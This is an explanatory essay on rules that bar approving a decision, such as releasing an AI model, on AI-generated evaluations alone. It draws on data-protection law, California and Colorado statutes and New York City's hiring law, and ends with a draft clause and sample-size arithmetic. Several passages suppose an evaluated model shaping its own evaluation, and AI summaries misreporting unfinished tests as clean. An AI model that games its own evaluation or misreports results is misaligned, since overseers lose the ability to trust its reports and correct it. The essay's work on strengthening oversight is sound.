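# Rules against approving on AI evaluations alone: how to write, follow and audit them

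## What the rule requires beyond a human signature

Under a non-sufficiency rule, an AI system's evaluation may count towards an approval but may not be its only justification or, in some versions, its main one. Early examples come from data-protection law, which since 1978 has limited what an authority or a company may decide about a person from a computer profile. The same kind of rule can bind an AI developer that relies on tests that other AI systems ran, graded or summarised when it decides whether to release a model, merge a code change or accept a risk assessment.

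Under the rule, an organisation may still use the AI evaluation and may even require a pass, but a pass is not enough for approval. Someone must also give another reason to approve, supported by evidence from outside the AI evaluation.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A recorded decision that lets something proceed or take effect | A manager's decision to dismiss an employee |
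| AI evaluation | A score, verdict, test result or summary that an AI system produced, graded or analysed | A fraud score on an insurance claim |
| AI judge | A model that grades another system's output against stated criteria | A model that reads a chatbot's answers and marks each one safe or unsafe |
| Optimisation output | The option that an automated search ranked best by a chosen measure | The cheapest of 500 staff rosters that a program generated |
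| Sole basis | The AI evaluation is the only reason for the decision | A firm rejects an applicant because her test score fell below 60 |
| Primary basis | Other reasons exist, but the AI evaluation carries the most weight | The firm also reads her CV, but gives the score more weight |
| Independent human ground | A reason a person can state and defend whose evidence does not derive from the AI evaluation under review | An engineer reproduces a fault by hand and sees that the fix removes it |

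"Most weight" can mean more weight than any other single criterion or more than all the others combined. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, as the National Law Review reports them, cover an employer who relies solely on a tool's output, weights it more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, AGORA's unofficial copy of the rules, includes scores and tags among these outputs. If an employer gives the tool 40% of the weight and two human criteria 30% each, the rules apply because the tool outweighs each human criterion, even though the two together outweigh the tool.

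### The release committee

Suppose an AI developer has finished training a new model, and a committee of five people must decide whether to release it. The developer's safety suite gives the model 2,000 prompts, and an AI judge marks each answer acceptable or unacceptable under a written policy. The developer allows at most 20 unacceptable answers (1%). The judge marks 12 as unacceptable (0.6%), so the model passes. Another AI system summarizes the results on one page, and the committee meets to decide.

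Developers already tie such decisions to test results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published safety policies. The policies METR studied set capability thresholds and commit the companies to test whether a model is approaching them. In the approval process described in *Safety Security Framework* (2025), decision-makers compare the assessed risk with a set of risk tiers and check whether the safeguards match that risk before development, release or use goes ahead.

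Many organisations also have a signature rule, which specifies who decides. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), Anthropic's 2025 plan called for a written capability report and sign-off from the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) call the general form of this rule "human-in-command". In their example, an AI system predicts safety risks in a clinical trial, and a researcher approves, modifies or rejects its recommendation.

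Suppose the five members read the one-page summary, find nothing odd in it, and sign a record whose only stated reason for the release is that the model passed the safety suite. They have satisfied the signature rule, because authorised people with the power to refuse made the decision and put their names on the record. But they have broken the non-sufficiency rule, because without the AI evaluation the record contains no reason for the release.

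In a second version of this case, a member who knows biology spends two days before the meeting asking the model her own questions. She reads the answers herself, records that the model refused or gave nothing beyond a textbook, and attaches the transcripts. The committee cites both the suite and her report. The outcome and the signatures are the same as before, but the approval now has a ground that would remain without the suite, which is enough under a rule against sole reliance. Under a rule against primary reliance, the committee would also have to show that her two days of questioning weighed at least as much as the suite's 2,000 graded answers, which is much harder.

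If she had instead released the model by herself based on her transcripts, she would have met the requirement for an independent ground but broken the rule on who has authority to release it.

In *Minding the machine*, a legal analysis of the European directive of 1995, Bygrave (2000) argued that a decision can rest solely on automated processing even when an organisation has "formally ascribed" it to a person. This happens if nobody actively assesses the machine's result before it becomes the decision. His test is easier to pass than one that requires an independent ground. A committee member who examined the suite's results closely and agreed with them would pass it, even with no evidence beyond the suite.

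Outsiders can rarely tell which of these happened. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published policies, concludes that providers keep discretion at key decision points and that most lack mechanisms for independent oversight of safety decisions.

### Bans and validation rules

A ban on use goes further than a non-sufficiency rule. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites such a ban in the EU's AI Act, which bars employers and schools from using AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A comparable ban would stop the release committee from looking at the results of all 2,000 AI-graded tests, some of which may have caught real faults.

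A validation rule sets requirements for the tool but not for the decisions made with it. New York City's hiring law is mostly of this type. *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules*, a note by the law firm Paul Hastings, explains that an employer must obtain an independent bias audit of the tool and notify the applicants and employees it affects. The City uses the wording about sole and heaviest reliance to define which tools need the audit. Once an employer has obtained the audit and given the notices, this law allows it to decide on the score alone. NIST, the American standards institute, likewise advises developers in its voluntary guidance to demonstrate a system's validity and reliability before they deploy it.

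In the release case, a validation rule might have the developer check the AI judge against expert graders on a sample of answers, and the committee would do well to ask for that. But a decision based on an accurate tool can still be wrong. Mukundan and his co-authors give the example of a hiring system that accurately predicts how long employees stay. An employer takes a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. Even if the forecast is right, retention depends on working conditions and outside offers as well as on character, so the employer hasn't shown that the applicant lacks diligence or that rejection is the right response.

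### The wording from 1978 to the GDPR

Article 2 of the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text of what became the French law of 6 January 1978, set a stricter rule for courts than for administrative and private bodies. A court decision involving an assessment of human conduct could not have an automated profile of the person as its basis ("pour fondement"), so judges could not rely on a profile even in part. Administrative and private decisions could not have a profile as their *sole* basis ("pour seul fondement"), so a ministry or a bank could use one along with other reasons. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results that were used against them.

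France kept this division. Forteza (2018) proposed it again for the revised data-protection law in *Amendement N° CL104*, and a National Assembly committee adopted her text that April.

The European Union adopted only the limit on sole reliance. According to Bygrave, the European Commission proposed in 1990 a right not to be subject to a decision that had a profile as its "sole basis", and in 1992 it confined the right to decisions "adversely affecting" the person. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive dropped that phrase. The article covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or significantly affect him, and that are "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects". Its examples of such aspects include performance at work and creditworthiness.

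Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), succeeded the earlier rule and no longer requires that the processing evaluate personal aspects. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", so its reach depends heavily on how courts read "solely". It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Article 22 remains in force in the EU, while Articles 22A to 22D have replaced it in the United Kingdom.

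None of these provisions governs the release committee, since they protect people and the committee is judging a model, but two of their features are relevant to writing a new rule. First, the remedy under Article 15 was weak. On Bygrave's reading, an organisation that received a valid objection had to review its criteria critically, but did not have to change them or add others. Second, the Commission was concerned about wrongful refusals. In 1992 it was content for a bank to grant loans on an automated score alone, but wanted a "flesh and blood" study of the case when the score was negative. For a model release the dangerous error is a wrongful pass, so a developer can sensibly let an AI-graded failure stop a release by itself and require independent grounds only for going ahead.

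### Reasons for having such a rule

Three reasons support rules of this kind, and they do not all support the same rule.

An AI evaluator may be wrong in ways that its own tests miss. Suppose the AI judge in the release case flags only one in three of the answers that the policy forbids, and never flags an acceptable one. The 12 answers it flagged would then imply 36 bad answers, or 1.8%, and the model should have failed. Running the suite again with the same judge would give roughly the same 0.6%, and a second judge trained on the same graded examples might well agree. Mukundan and his co-authors warn of both effects in assessments of people: several indicators can agree because they share a bias, and randomly splitting one dataset into training and test halves can leave the same artefact in each.

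They also put the point in a mathematical form that applies to safety tests. Let *o* be everything the suite records and *z* a fact it cannot record, such as whether the model behaves safely in real use. Any joint distribution of the two factors as p(o, z) = p(o) · q(z | o). The suite can at best establish p(o), how often each recorded result occurs. It cannot establish q(z | o), how likely the model is to be safe in real use given those results. A model with 12 bad marks is safe under one choice of q and dangerous under another, and both choices fit the records perfectly. More runs of the same suite improve the estimate of p(o) but don't help the committee choose between them. To choose, it needs an assumption it can defend or another kind of evidence.

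The one-page summary can also introduce errors. Mukundan and his co-authors cite an evaluation of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency-department visits, in which 42% contained invented material and 47% left out something clinically relevant, though the average potential harm was low. GPT-4 is several generations old, so those rates are weak evidence about current models, but the type of mistake is still relevant. A summary that turns a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy" reads smoothly but changes the meaning. A summary for the committee could similarly report an unfinished test as one that found no problems.

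All this is a strong argument for different evidence but a weaker one for *human* evidence. A second instrument, built by other people on other data, might expose the judge's blind spot as well as the biologist could. Mukundan and his co-authors point out that human assessments, such as interviews and work samples, need validation just as an AI score does.

The case for a human ground rests more on answerability, meaning that someone must be able to explain and defend the reasons for a decision. In a 1992 passage that Bygrave quotes, the Commission worried that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so that the human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility. If the released model later does harm and an investigator asks the committee why it expected otherwise, answering "it passed the suite" only refers the investigator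 to an AI judge that nobody can hold to account. A signature alone can make matters worse. Kandikatla and Radeljić pass on a warning from medical ethics about the "moral crumple zone", in which doctors and patients take the blame for failures of an opaque system. They conclude that merely inserting a human does not settle who is accountable.

Ben Green argued in 2022 that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. His objection also applies to a non-sufficiency rule, because a committee that has already made up its mind from the evaluation suite can afterwards write a reason that sounds like human judgment. Requiring evidence, such as the biologist's transcripts, makes this more laborious and easier to detect, but how often reviewers would still do it has to be measured.

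The remaining reason is that an evaluated system may influence its own evaluation. The data-protection texts have no equivalent, since a loan applicant does not write the bank's scoring program. The evaluated system and its evaluator are not separate in this way if an AI developer trained the new model on the AI judge's grades, because that training rewarded whatever the judge accepts, even by mistake. They are even less separate if the judge is an earlier version of the same model, or if developers let a model help build and analyse its own tests. Independence therefore requires more than a human author. If the biologist had asked the new model to choose her questions and sort the answers, much of the evidence in her report would have passed through the system under review, even though the report carried her name.

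## Writing the rule: what it covers and how much reliance it forbids

The drafter of a non-sufficiency rule must decide which approvals and AI outputs it covers, how much reliance it allows, who must prove compliance, and what happens when nobody can confirm what the AI reported. Two American states settled these points differently in 2026. California's SB 947 limits how far an employer may rely on an automated output to discipline or dismiss someone. Colorado's SB 26-189 sets no limit on reliance, but it requires an organisation that lets an automated output influence a decision about a person to give that person notice and, if the decision goes against them, an explanation and often a human review. Neither law applies to a committee releasing an AI model, but their wording and amendments are useful to anyone writing a rule for one.

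### Which approvals

Governor Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026), it binds all public and private employers in California, whatever their size. It covers only the discipline and termination of employees, so it doesn't stop an employer from rejecting a job applicant on a score alone.

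Earlier versions of the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) also covered independent contractors and "deactivation", which is when a platform locks a driver or courier out of its app. Legislators removed both, so the law now leaves out many of the people whom software manages most closely.

An AI developer must similarly decide what counts as a "release". A company might give a new model to its own staff in March, to a hundred customers in May and to the public in July. If the rule covers only the public release, the model will have been in use inside the company for four months on the basis of the AI-graded suite. It is safer to cover every step that widens access, including internal use.

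The drafter also has to identify when the decision is really made, which may be before the formal approval. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On the facts before the Court, a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges also worried that applicants would lack protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, claimed it had made no decision.

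The same gap can exist inside a company. Suppose the testing team reports the suite's 12 unacceptable answers as "below the risk threshold", and company policy is to release any model with that status unless someone objects. The committee still votes, but the testing team has effectively made the decision. The rule should therefore cover both the final vote and any earlier finding that normally leads to approval.

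### Which AI outputs

SB 947 defines an automated decision system as one whose "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation, assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The system can use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, so there is no need to settle whether a simple scoring formula counts as AI. The definition excludes calculators, databases, firewalls and spam filters.

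Colorado's statute has a similar list of outputs but a more troublesome exclusion. It leaves out tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). That may be sensible for a hiring department, which would otherwise have to give notice whenever it used software to tidy a CV. In the release case, the exclusion would exempt the one-page summary, which is all that most committee members read, so a developer's rule should include summaries.

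The rule needs to name optimisation outputs separately because the committee may never see a score. Suppose an automated search tries 500 combinations of safety settings, ranks them by their results on the suite, and shows the committee the best three. The members can debate those three without mentioning a number, but the search has already discarded 497 options that nobody looked at. Colorado's drafters saw this problem, and the August draft in the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) covered an output that "constrains an option set" or "sets a threshold". Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) reports that the adopted rules cover outputs that filter, organise or narrow the information a decision-maker considers.

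### How much reliance

"Solely" is the oldest threshold and the easiest to avoid, because any real human assessment can take a decision outside it. The United Kingdom kept the word in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but defined a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Like Bygrave's test, it covers a person who signs without assessing the decision, but probably not one who studies a score carefully and then follows it.

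California's privacy agency was more specific. Its regulations on automated decision-making cover technology that a business uses to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, which means using the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The agency's 2024 draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a decision, such as a score that the reviewer treats as a primary factor, but the agency dropped that part. A business whose reviewers meet the three conditions can therefore give a score most of the weight and remain outside the regulations. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes California's and Colorado's thresholds as vastly different, though businesses have to comply with both from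 1 January 2027.

Another formula comes from *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a prison sentence. The trial judge had mentioned the defendant's high scores on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The court upheld the sentence but ruled that such a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. It also required judges to explain the other factors that independently support the sentence.

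That second requirement comes close to requiring an independent human ground, but the court applied it leniently. The Supreme Court gave weight to the trial judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Any decision-maker can say this, perhaps sincerely, and nobody can check it. A drafter who borrows the word "determinative" should ask for the other reasons and their evidence, and give no credit for a statement that the decision would have been the same anyway.

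| Law or ruling | Threshold | What the human contributes | What follows if the decision meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "Based solely on automated processing" | A real assessment takes the decision outside the rule | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| SCHUFA (2023) | A third party "draws strongly" on a score | A lender's later signature doesn't help if it nearly always follows the score | Article 22 applies to the scoring itself |
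| UK Act of 2025 | "No meaningful human involvement" | Involvement that is more than formal | The person can obtain information, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| California's privacy regulations | "Replace or substantially replace" human decision-making | Understanding, analysis and authority | The business owes notice, access and in some cases an opt-out |
| *State v. Loomis* (2016) | Score is determinative | The judge explains other factors that independently support the sentence | The court has misused the score |
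| SB 947 | "Rely solely" or "primarily" rely | A person corroborates the decision | Sole reliance is unlawful; primary reliance requires corroboration and notice |
| SB 26-189 | Output "materially influences" the decision | Independent review can rebut a presumption of influence | The organisation owes notice, explanation and often review |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Sole reliance, heaviest single weight, or overruling other conclusions | Other criteria must weigh at least as much | The employer needs a bias audit and must give notice |

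The consequence in the last column limits which threshold a drafter can put in the second. Colorado can set its threshold very low because an organisation that meets it mostly has to inform people and offer them a review. A developer's prohibition with the same threshold would come close to banning AI evaluations, since any committee member who had read the suite's results would have been influenced by them. A prohibition needs a higher threshold, and "sole or primary basis" is the obvious candidate. LUMINA-30, a self-published, non-binding framework with no known adopters, uses that phrase.

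### Sole and primary reliance in SB 947

Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews, witness interviews, or the same data that was "collected or used to produce" the output.

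The legislature weakened the rule in stages before arriving at this text. A California Assembly committee analysis of the 2025 predecessor bill described a ban on relying *primarily* on the system. The version the governor vetoed barred only sole reliance. The spring version of the 2026 bill required an employer to have an independent investigation even when the output had only assisted the decision, according to the California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis. In the Legislature's June analysis, only primary reliance triggered the investigation. The final amendments, which LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) dates to 21 August, deleted the words "independent investigation" and allowed the tool's own data as corroboration.

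That last change matters because, under the text, an officer may corroborate a decision with the same data the tool used. Suppose a warehouse program calculates from scanner logs that an employee works at 61% of the target rate. A personnel officer opens the same logs, gets the same figure and signs. If the employee's scanner failed for two shifts, both calculations leave out the same work. An officer with a duty to investigate independently would have had a reason to ask the supervisor, who might have known about the scanner.

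The law firm Crowell & Moring advises that a person must "genuinely corroborate" the decision and that rubber-stamping won't satisfy the statute. A court may well agree, but the statute doesn't use the word "genuinely" or require the reviewer to look beyond the tool's data. The National Law Review reads the duty more literally, as corroboration using the same information as the system.

The statute also leaves "primarily" undefined. A year earlier, Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* had pointed out that the vetoed bill gave employers no clear guidance on where sole reliance ends and primary reliance begins. A court could weigh the output against each of the other reasons separately or against all of them together, or it could ask whether the employer would have dismissed the employee without the output. The last test does not always identify a primary reason.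 If an employer dismisses someone over a low score and two written warnings, and would not have acted on the score or the warnings alone, both made the difference and the test cannot show which was primary.

Employers have an incentive to deny primary reliance, because an employer that admits it must send the employee a separate written notice. The notice must state that the employer primarily relied on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact person and mention the employee's right to a description of their own data. An earlier version would also have let the employee see the corroborating evidence, and so learn how the reviewer checked the output.

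A collective bargaining agreement can waive the law if the waiver is explicit and the agreement itself protects workers from algorithmic management. The law also exempts uses that federal law or a federal contract requires for aircraft development or defence work. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Employees have no separate right to sue under the law, though the National Law Review expects some to try to sue through a California statute that lets workers pursue labour-code penalties.

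SB 947 kept a rule about sole reliance, but an amendment to another Californian bill, AB 1979, deleted a "based solely" ban. A drafter under pressure to compromise can end up either giving up the limit on reliance or keeping it but accepting a weaker check. The weaker check is harder to notice because the main prohibition is still there.

### Who has to prove it

Outsiders rarely know how much weight a decision-maker gave to a score, so who has the burden of proof can matter more than how much reliance the rule forbids. Under SB 947, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the corroboration and notice requirements. This partly makes up for the vagueness of "primarily", because an employer without records will struggle to prove either.

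However, the clause omits termination, where including it would help a dismissed employee most. In the enacted text, the burden shifts when an employer used the system for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". The August amendments added this clause but deleted "deactivation" elsewhere in the bill, leaving "disciplinary or termination" as the standard phrase. Both law-firm summaries describe the clause as covering termination, and a court may agree by treating dismissal as a form of discipline. But an employer's lawyer can now argue that termination isn't covered, an argument the legislature surely didn't intend to provide. When a drafter narrows a rule late, someone should search the whole text for the old terms.

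Colorado uses a presumption, and its statute applies when an output is more than a "de minimis" (trivial) factor in a decision. The Attorney General's August draft added that a factor is not trivial just because others mattered more. Under the draft, whether an output was trivial depended on whether the decision-maker saw it before deciding, saw the primary evidence and judged independently, and whether the decision agreed with the output.

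The presumption changed during consultation. The August proposal contained two alternative standards, which according to Byte Back (2026) differed mainly in how hard it would be for an employer to rebut the presumption. In the October draft, the presumption arose if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it (National Law Review, *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus*). At the hearing on 26 October, some participants wanted the test to depend on reliance, and others defended the presumption (Legal 500, *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate*, 2026).

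The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text of Rule 6.2. Under this rule, an output that ranks, scores, classifies or recommends is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the organisation reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". On this wording, the presumption applies once the organisation has reviewed the score, and the decision no longer has to match it.

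An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Relevant evidence includes:

- an independent review or analysis of substantial information other than the output;
- enough time to carry it out;
- authority to do so;
- knowledge of the subject;
- a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In the rules' worked example, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, the manager cannot rebut the presumption.

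Only the biologist on the release committee would pass this test. She could produce her transcripts, and she had two days, the right expertise and a vote. Her four colleagues had authority but did no independent review. They read a one-page summary of the suite's results, so the presumption would stand for their votes. A rule for a committee therefore has to specify whether one member's independent work can support everyone's vote. It reasonably can if the others read that work and cite it in the record.

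When someone asks for a review of an adverse decision, Colorado requires a reviewer who can approve, modify or override it. According to Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), the reviewer must also be trained, consider the relevant available evidence and not simply default to the AI's output. Under the adopted rules, AI may not assist in the review. People have a right to this review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable, which could exclude many cases.

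Colorado's rules are still unproven as an enforcement tool. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, an organisation has 60 days to cure a violation, and individuals get no new right to sue. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the adopted rules still needed a formal opinion from the Attorney General and publication, and would become final 20 days later.

A court order delays enforcement further. Elon Musk's xAI had challenged Colorado's 2024 AI act, and on 27 April 2026 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved terms that both sides had requested. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to move for a preliminary injunction. The Attorney General may not begin enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on that motion, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). The National Law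 Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) notes that this timetable also covers rules under any act that replaces the 2024 one, so Moore & Van Allen treat the new act as frozen too.

The Attorney General has also said that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this statement is not binding and does not define "egregious" or "intentional". He wanted at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations. The Chamber has an interest in delay, but its objection is sound. An organisation that plans to be lenient about early mistakes should put a dated transition period in the rule so that reviewers know when full enforcement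 begins.

### When nobody can corroborate the output

Under SB 947, an employer may not use the output to make the decision if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. An employer with other sufficient reasons can still dismiss the employee.

The text is not entirely clear about what the reviewer must corroborate. The duty is to corroborate "the decision", but the consequence applies if the employer cannot corroborate "the ADS output". In the warehouse case, a supervisor's record of repeated lateness might support dismissal without confirming the 61% productivity figure. A better rule would require the reviewer to state whether the evidence supports the decision or the output.

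A developer should adapt SB 947's rule on uncorroborated output rather than copy it. In employment, the law protects a person from an unconfirmed accusation, so discarding the output is the cautious course. In a model release, an AI judge may report that the model gave dangerous instructions, and engineers may be unable to reproduce the answer. A committee that had to discard every uncorroborated output would ignore that warning and could go ahead with the release. Because the dangerous error in a release is a wrongful pass, only a *favourable* result should need corroboration. An unconfirmed failure should be able to hold up the release while someone investigates it.

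If nobody can corroborate a favourable result, the committee should disregard the evaluation and ask whether the remaining reasons justify release. Usually they won't, and the committee will have to postpone. The developer can foresee this delay, so it has a reason to gather the other evidence before the meeting.

### How New York City's employers could stay outside the rule

Under New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, employers decide for themselves whether they have met the narrow threshold that requires a bias audit. The answer depends on facts about the employer's own reasoning that an applicant cannot see.

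The comparison of weights is also easy to manipulate. Take the employer whose tool has 40% of the weight and is covered because two human criteria have only 30% each. If those criteria are an interview and a work sample, the employer can combine them into one "human assessment" with 60%. The tool then no longer outweighs any other criterion, so the law stops applying, although every applicant gets the same total as before.

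Stated weights also don't show which factor decides the outcome. Suppose the total is 0.3 × tool score + 0.7 × interview score. Among the finalists, tool scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, while interview scores are nearly all similar, with a standard deviation of 2. The tool then contributes a spread of 0.3 × 20 = 6 points to the total and the interview contributes 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the tool accounts for 6² / (6² + 1.4²), or about 95%, of the variance in the totals. The tool therefore largely decides who wins, even though the interview has more than twice its weight.

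The same thing can happen in a release committee whose human reviewers approve every model. Their reports may carry most of the formal weight, but when every report is favorable, only the suite's result can change the decision.

Evidence of compliance with Local Law 144 has been hard to find. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, or under 5% of employers in each case. The rest did not necessarily break the law, since some will have used no such tool and others will have decided that their use of one fell below the threshold. The law leaves that decision to employers and doesn't make them explain it, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, a situation the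 paper calls "null compliance".

The city's enforcement did not resolve the doubt. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. These are only potential violations, since the auditors too had limited knowledge of how employers used their tools, but a gap of that size suggests that the department was not looking very hard.

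A developer can close most of this loophole by making the rule apply whenever a decision-maker receives an AI evaluation, since an auditor can confirm receipt from access logs. A team that believes an approval falls outside the rule should have to record its reasons for the auditor to check, and failing to record them should itself be a breach.

### A clause for the release committee

The following clause combines these choices. No court or regulator has tested it.

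> 1. The committee may not approve wider access to a model if AI evaluations are the sole or primary basis for accepting a severe risk.
> 2. "AI evaluation" includes any score, verdict, test result, ranking, shortlist or summary that an AI system produced, graded, selected or analysed, even if a person passed it on.
> 3. AI evaluations are the primary basis unless the record contains an independent human ground that addresses the same risk and gives a competent reviewer substantial reason to accept that risk without the AI evaluations.
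> 4. If a committee member received an AI evaluation before voting, the committee must presume that the evaluation influenced the vote. Those proposing approval must prove compliance from records made before the vote.
> 5. The committee may not count a favourable AI evaluation as a reason for approval unless a named person has corroborated it. An unfavourable evaluation may stop approval by itself.

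"Any widening of access" covers internal use and limited trials as well as public release, so no one can put off applying the rule until the model is already in use. The rule restricts only approvals, so a refusal can rest on AI evaluations alone.

The words "accepting a severe risk" make the rule apply to each severe risk separately. In the second version of the release case, the biologist's questions gave the committee an independent ground about biological weapons, but not about whether the model could help someone attack a computer network. Her report would have been enough if the committee needed only one independent ground for the whole release. Under this clause, someone also has to examine the network risk. If there are four severe risks and each takes an expert two days, every approval requires eight expert-days. That is practical for a major release but probably not for every small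 extension of access, so a developer may want to let an earlier ground stand if nothing relevant to it has changed.

The words "selected" and "shortlist" make the rule cover the automated search that shows the committee three options out of 500. The phrase "even if a person passed it on" makes it cover the memo in which the engineer restates the AI judge's grades in her own words.

Paragraph 3 gives a test for "primary basis" because SB 947 shows the trouble that comes from leaving the phrase open. The test avoids percentages, which a committee can rearrange. The independent ground must give a competent person a substantial reason to accept the particular risk, but it doesn't have to justify the release by itself, since two days of questions could never replace 2,000 graded prompts. People will disagree about what counts as "substantial", but they can argue about it using the evidence in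 the record. They could not use that evidence to check a claim about how much the suite weighed in each member's mind.

The presumption in paragraph 4 follows Colorado's Rule 6.2. It means an auditor does not have to prove what members were thinking. The phrase "records made before the vote" excludes the sort of assurance the trial judge gave in *Loomis* and makes it harder for the committee to invent reasons after the decision.

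The rule requires that "a named person has corroborated it", so the committee knows whom to ask how they checked the result. The clause omits SB 947's permission to use the tool's own data, so a reviewer who only reruns the AI judge on the same 2,000 answers hasn't corroborated the result. A reviewer who grades a random sample of the answers by hand has at least checked the judge, though not the choice of prompts.

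## Deciding what counts as independent human grounds

The clause for the release committee asks for an independent human ground for each severe risk. To tell whether a particular test, report or opinion is one, the committee can check three conditions:

1. No AI system produced or selected the evidence.
2. A named person can state why the evidence supports the decision.
3. The check could have come out the other way, because a dangerous model would have had a real chance of failing it.

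The first condition allows a model's answers to a tester's questions, since they are the behaviour under examination. It bars every AI system from choosing the questions, picking which answers to read, or grading them. This includes systems that had no part in the evaluation under review, because different models often make the same mistakes. SB 947's list of acceptable corroboration would not satisfy the condition because it includes the tool's own data.

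The second condition requires the tester to say what she looked at, what she saw and how it bears on the risk, so "the testers are comfortable" is not a ground. The third condition excludes checks that nearly always produce the same result, such as a demonstration in which staff ask ten questions they already know the model will refuse.

| Evidence | Counts if | Does not count if |
|---|---|---|
| Human-run test | The tester writes the questions and reads the answers | A model proposed the questions or sorted the answers |
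| Trial with human participants | People score the results, and the trial is large enough to reveal a dangerous effect | An AI judge scores the results |
| Field data | Staff read all incident reports or a random sample | An AI monitor decides which incidents staff see |
| Human-read sample of raw transcripts | Chance picks the transcripts, and there are enough of them | The AI judge picks them, or the reader sees only a handful |
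| Expert opinion | The expert has examined other evidence and can say what would have changed her mind | The expert has only read the AI results |
| AI-written summary | Never by itself, though it may lead a person to evidence worth checking | |
| Second model's verdict | Never, because it is another AI evaluation | |

In a trial, researchers might ask 60 volunteers to plan a laboratory procedure, give half of them the model, and have biologists score the plans without knowing who used it. With only six volunteers, even a dangerous model might make no visible difference, so a reassuring result would mean little. An absence of complaints in field data is also poor evidence about misuse, however many people used the model, because a user who got dangerous help has no reason to complain.

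### How many transcripts to read

The size of a human-read sample determines how likely it is to contradict a mistaken AI evaluation. In the earlier case, the AI judge flagged only 12 of 36 forbidden answers, so the other 24 are among the 1,988 answers it passed. If a person reads *n* of those 1,988 at random, the chance of finding at least one forbidden answer is about 1 − (1 − n/1,988)²⁴. That is 11% for 10 answers, 71% for 100 and 98% for 300.

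Someone who reads 300 transcripts should find three or four. She would find at least two about nine times in ten, and two would be enough to put the estimated total above the developer's limit of 20. The committee can therefore treat 300 clean transcripts as real evidence, whereas ten clean transcripts would have been likely either way.

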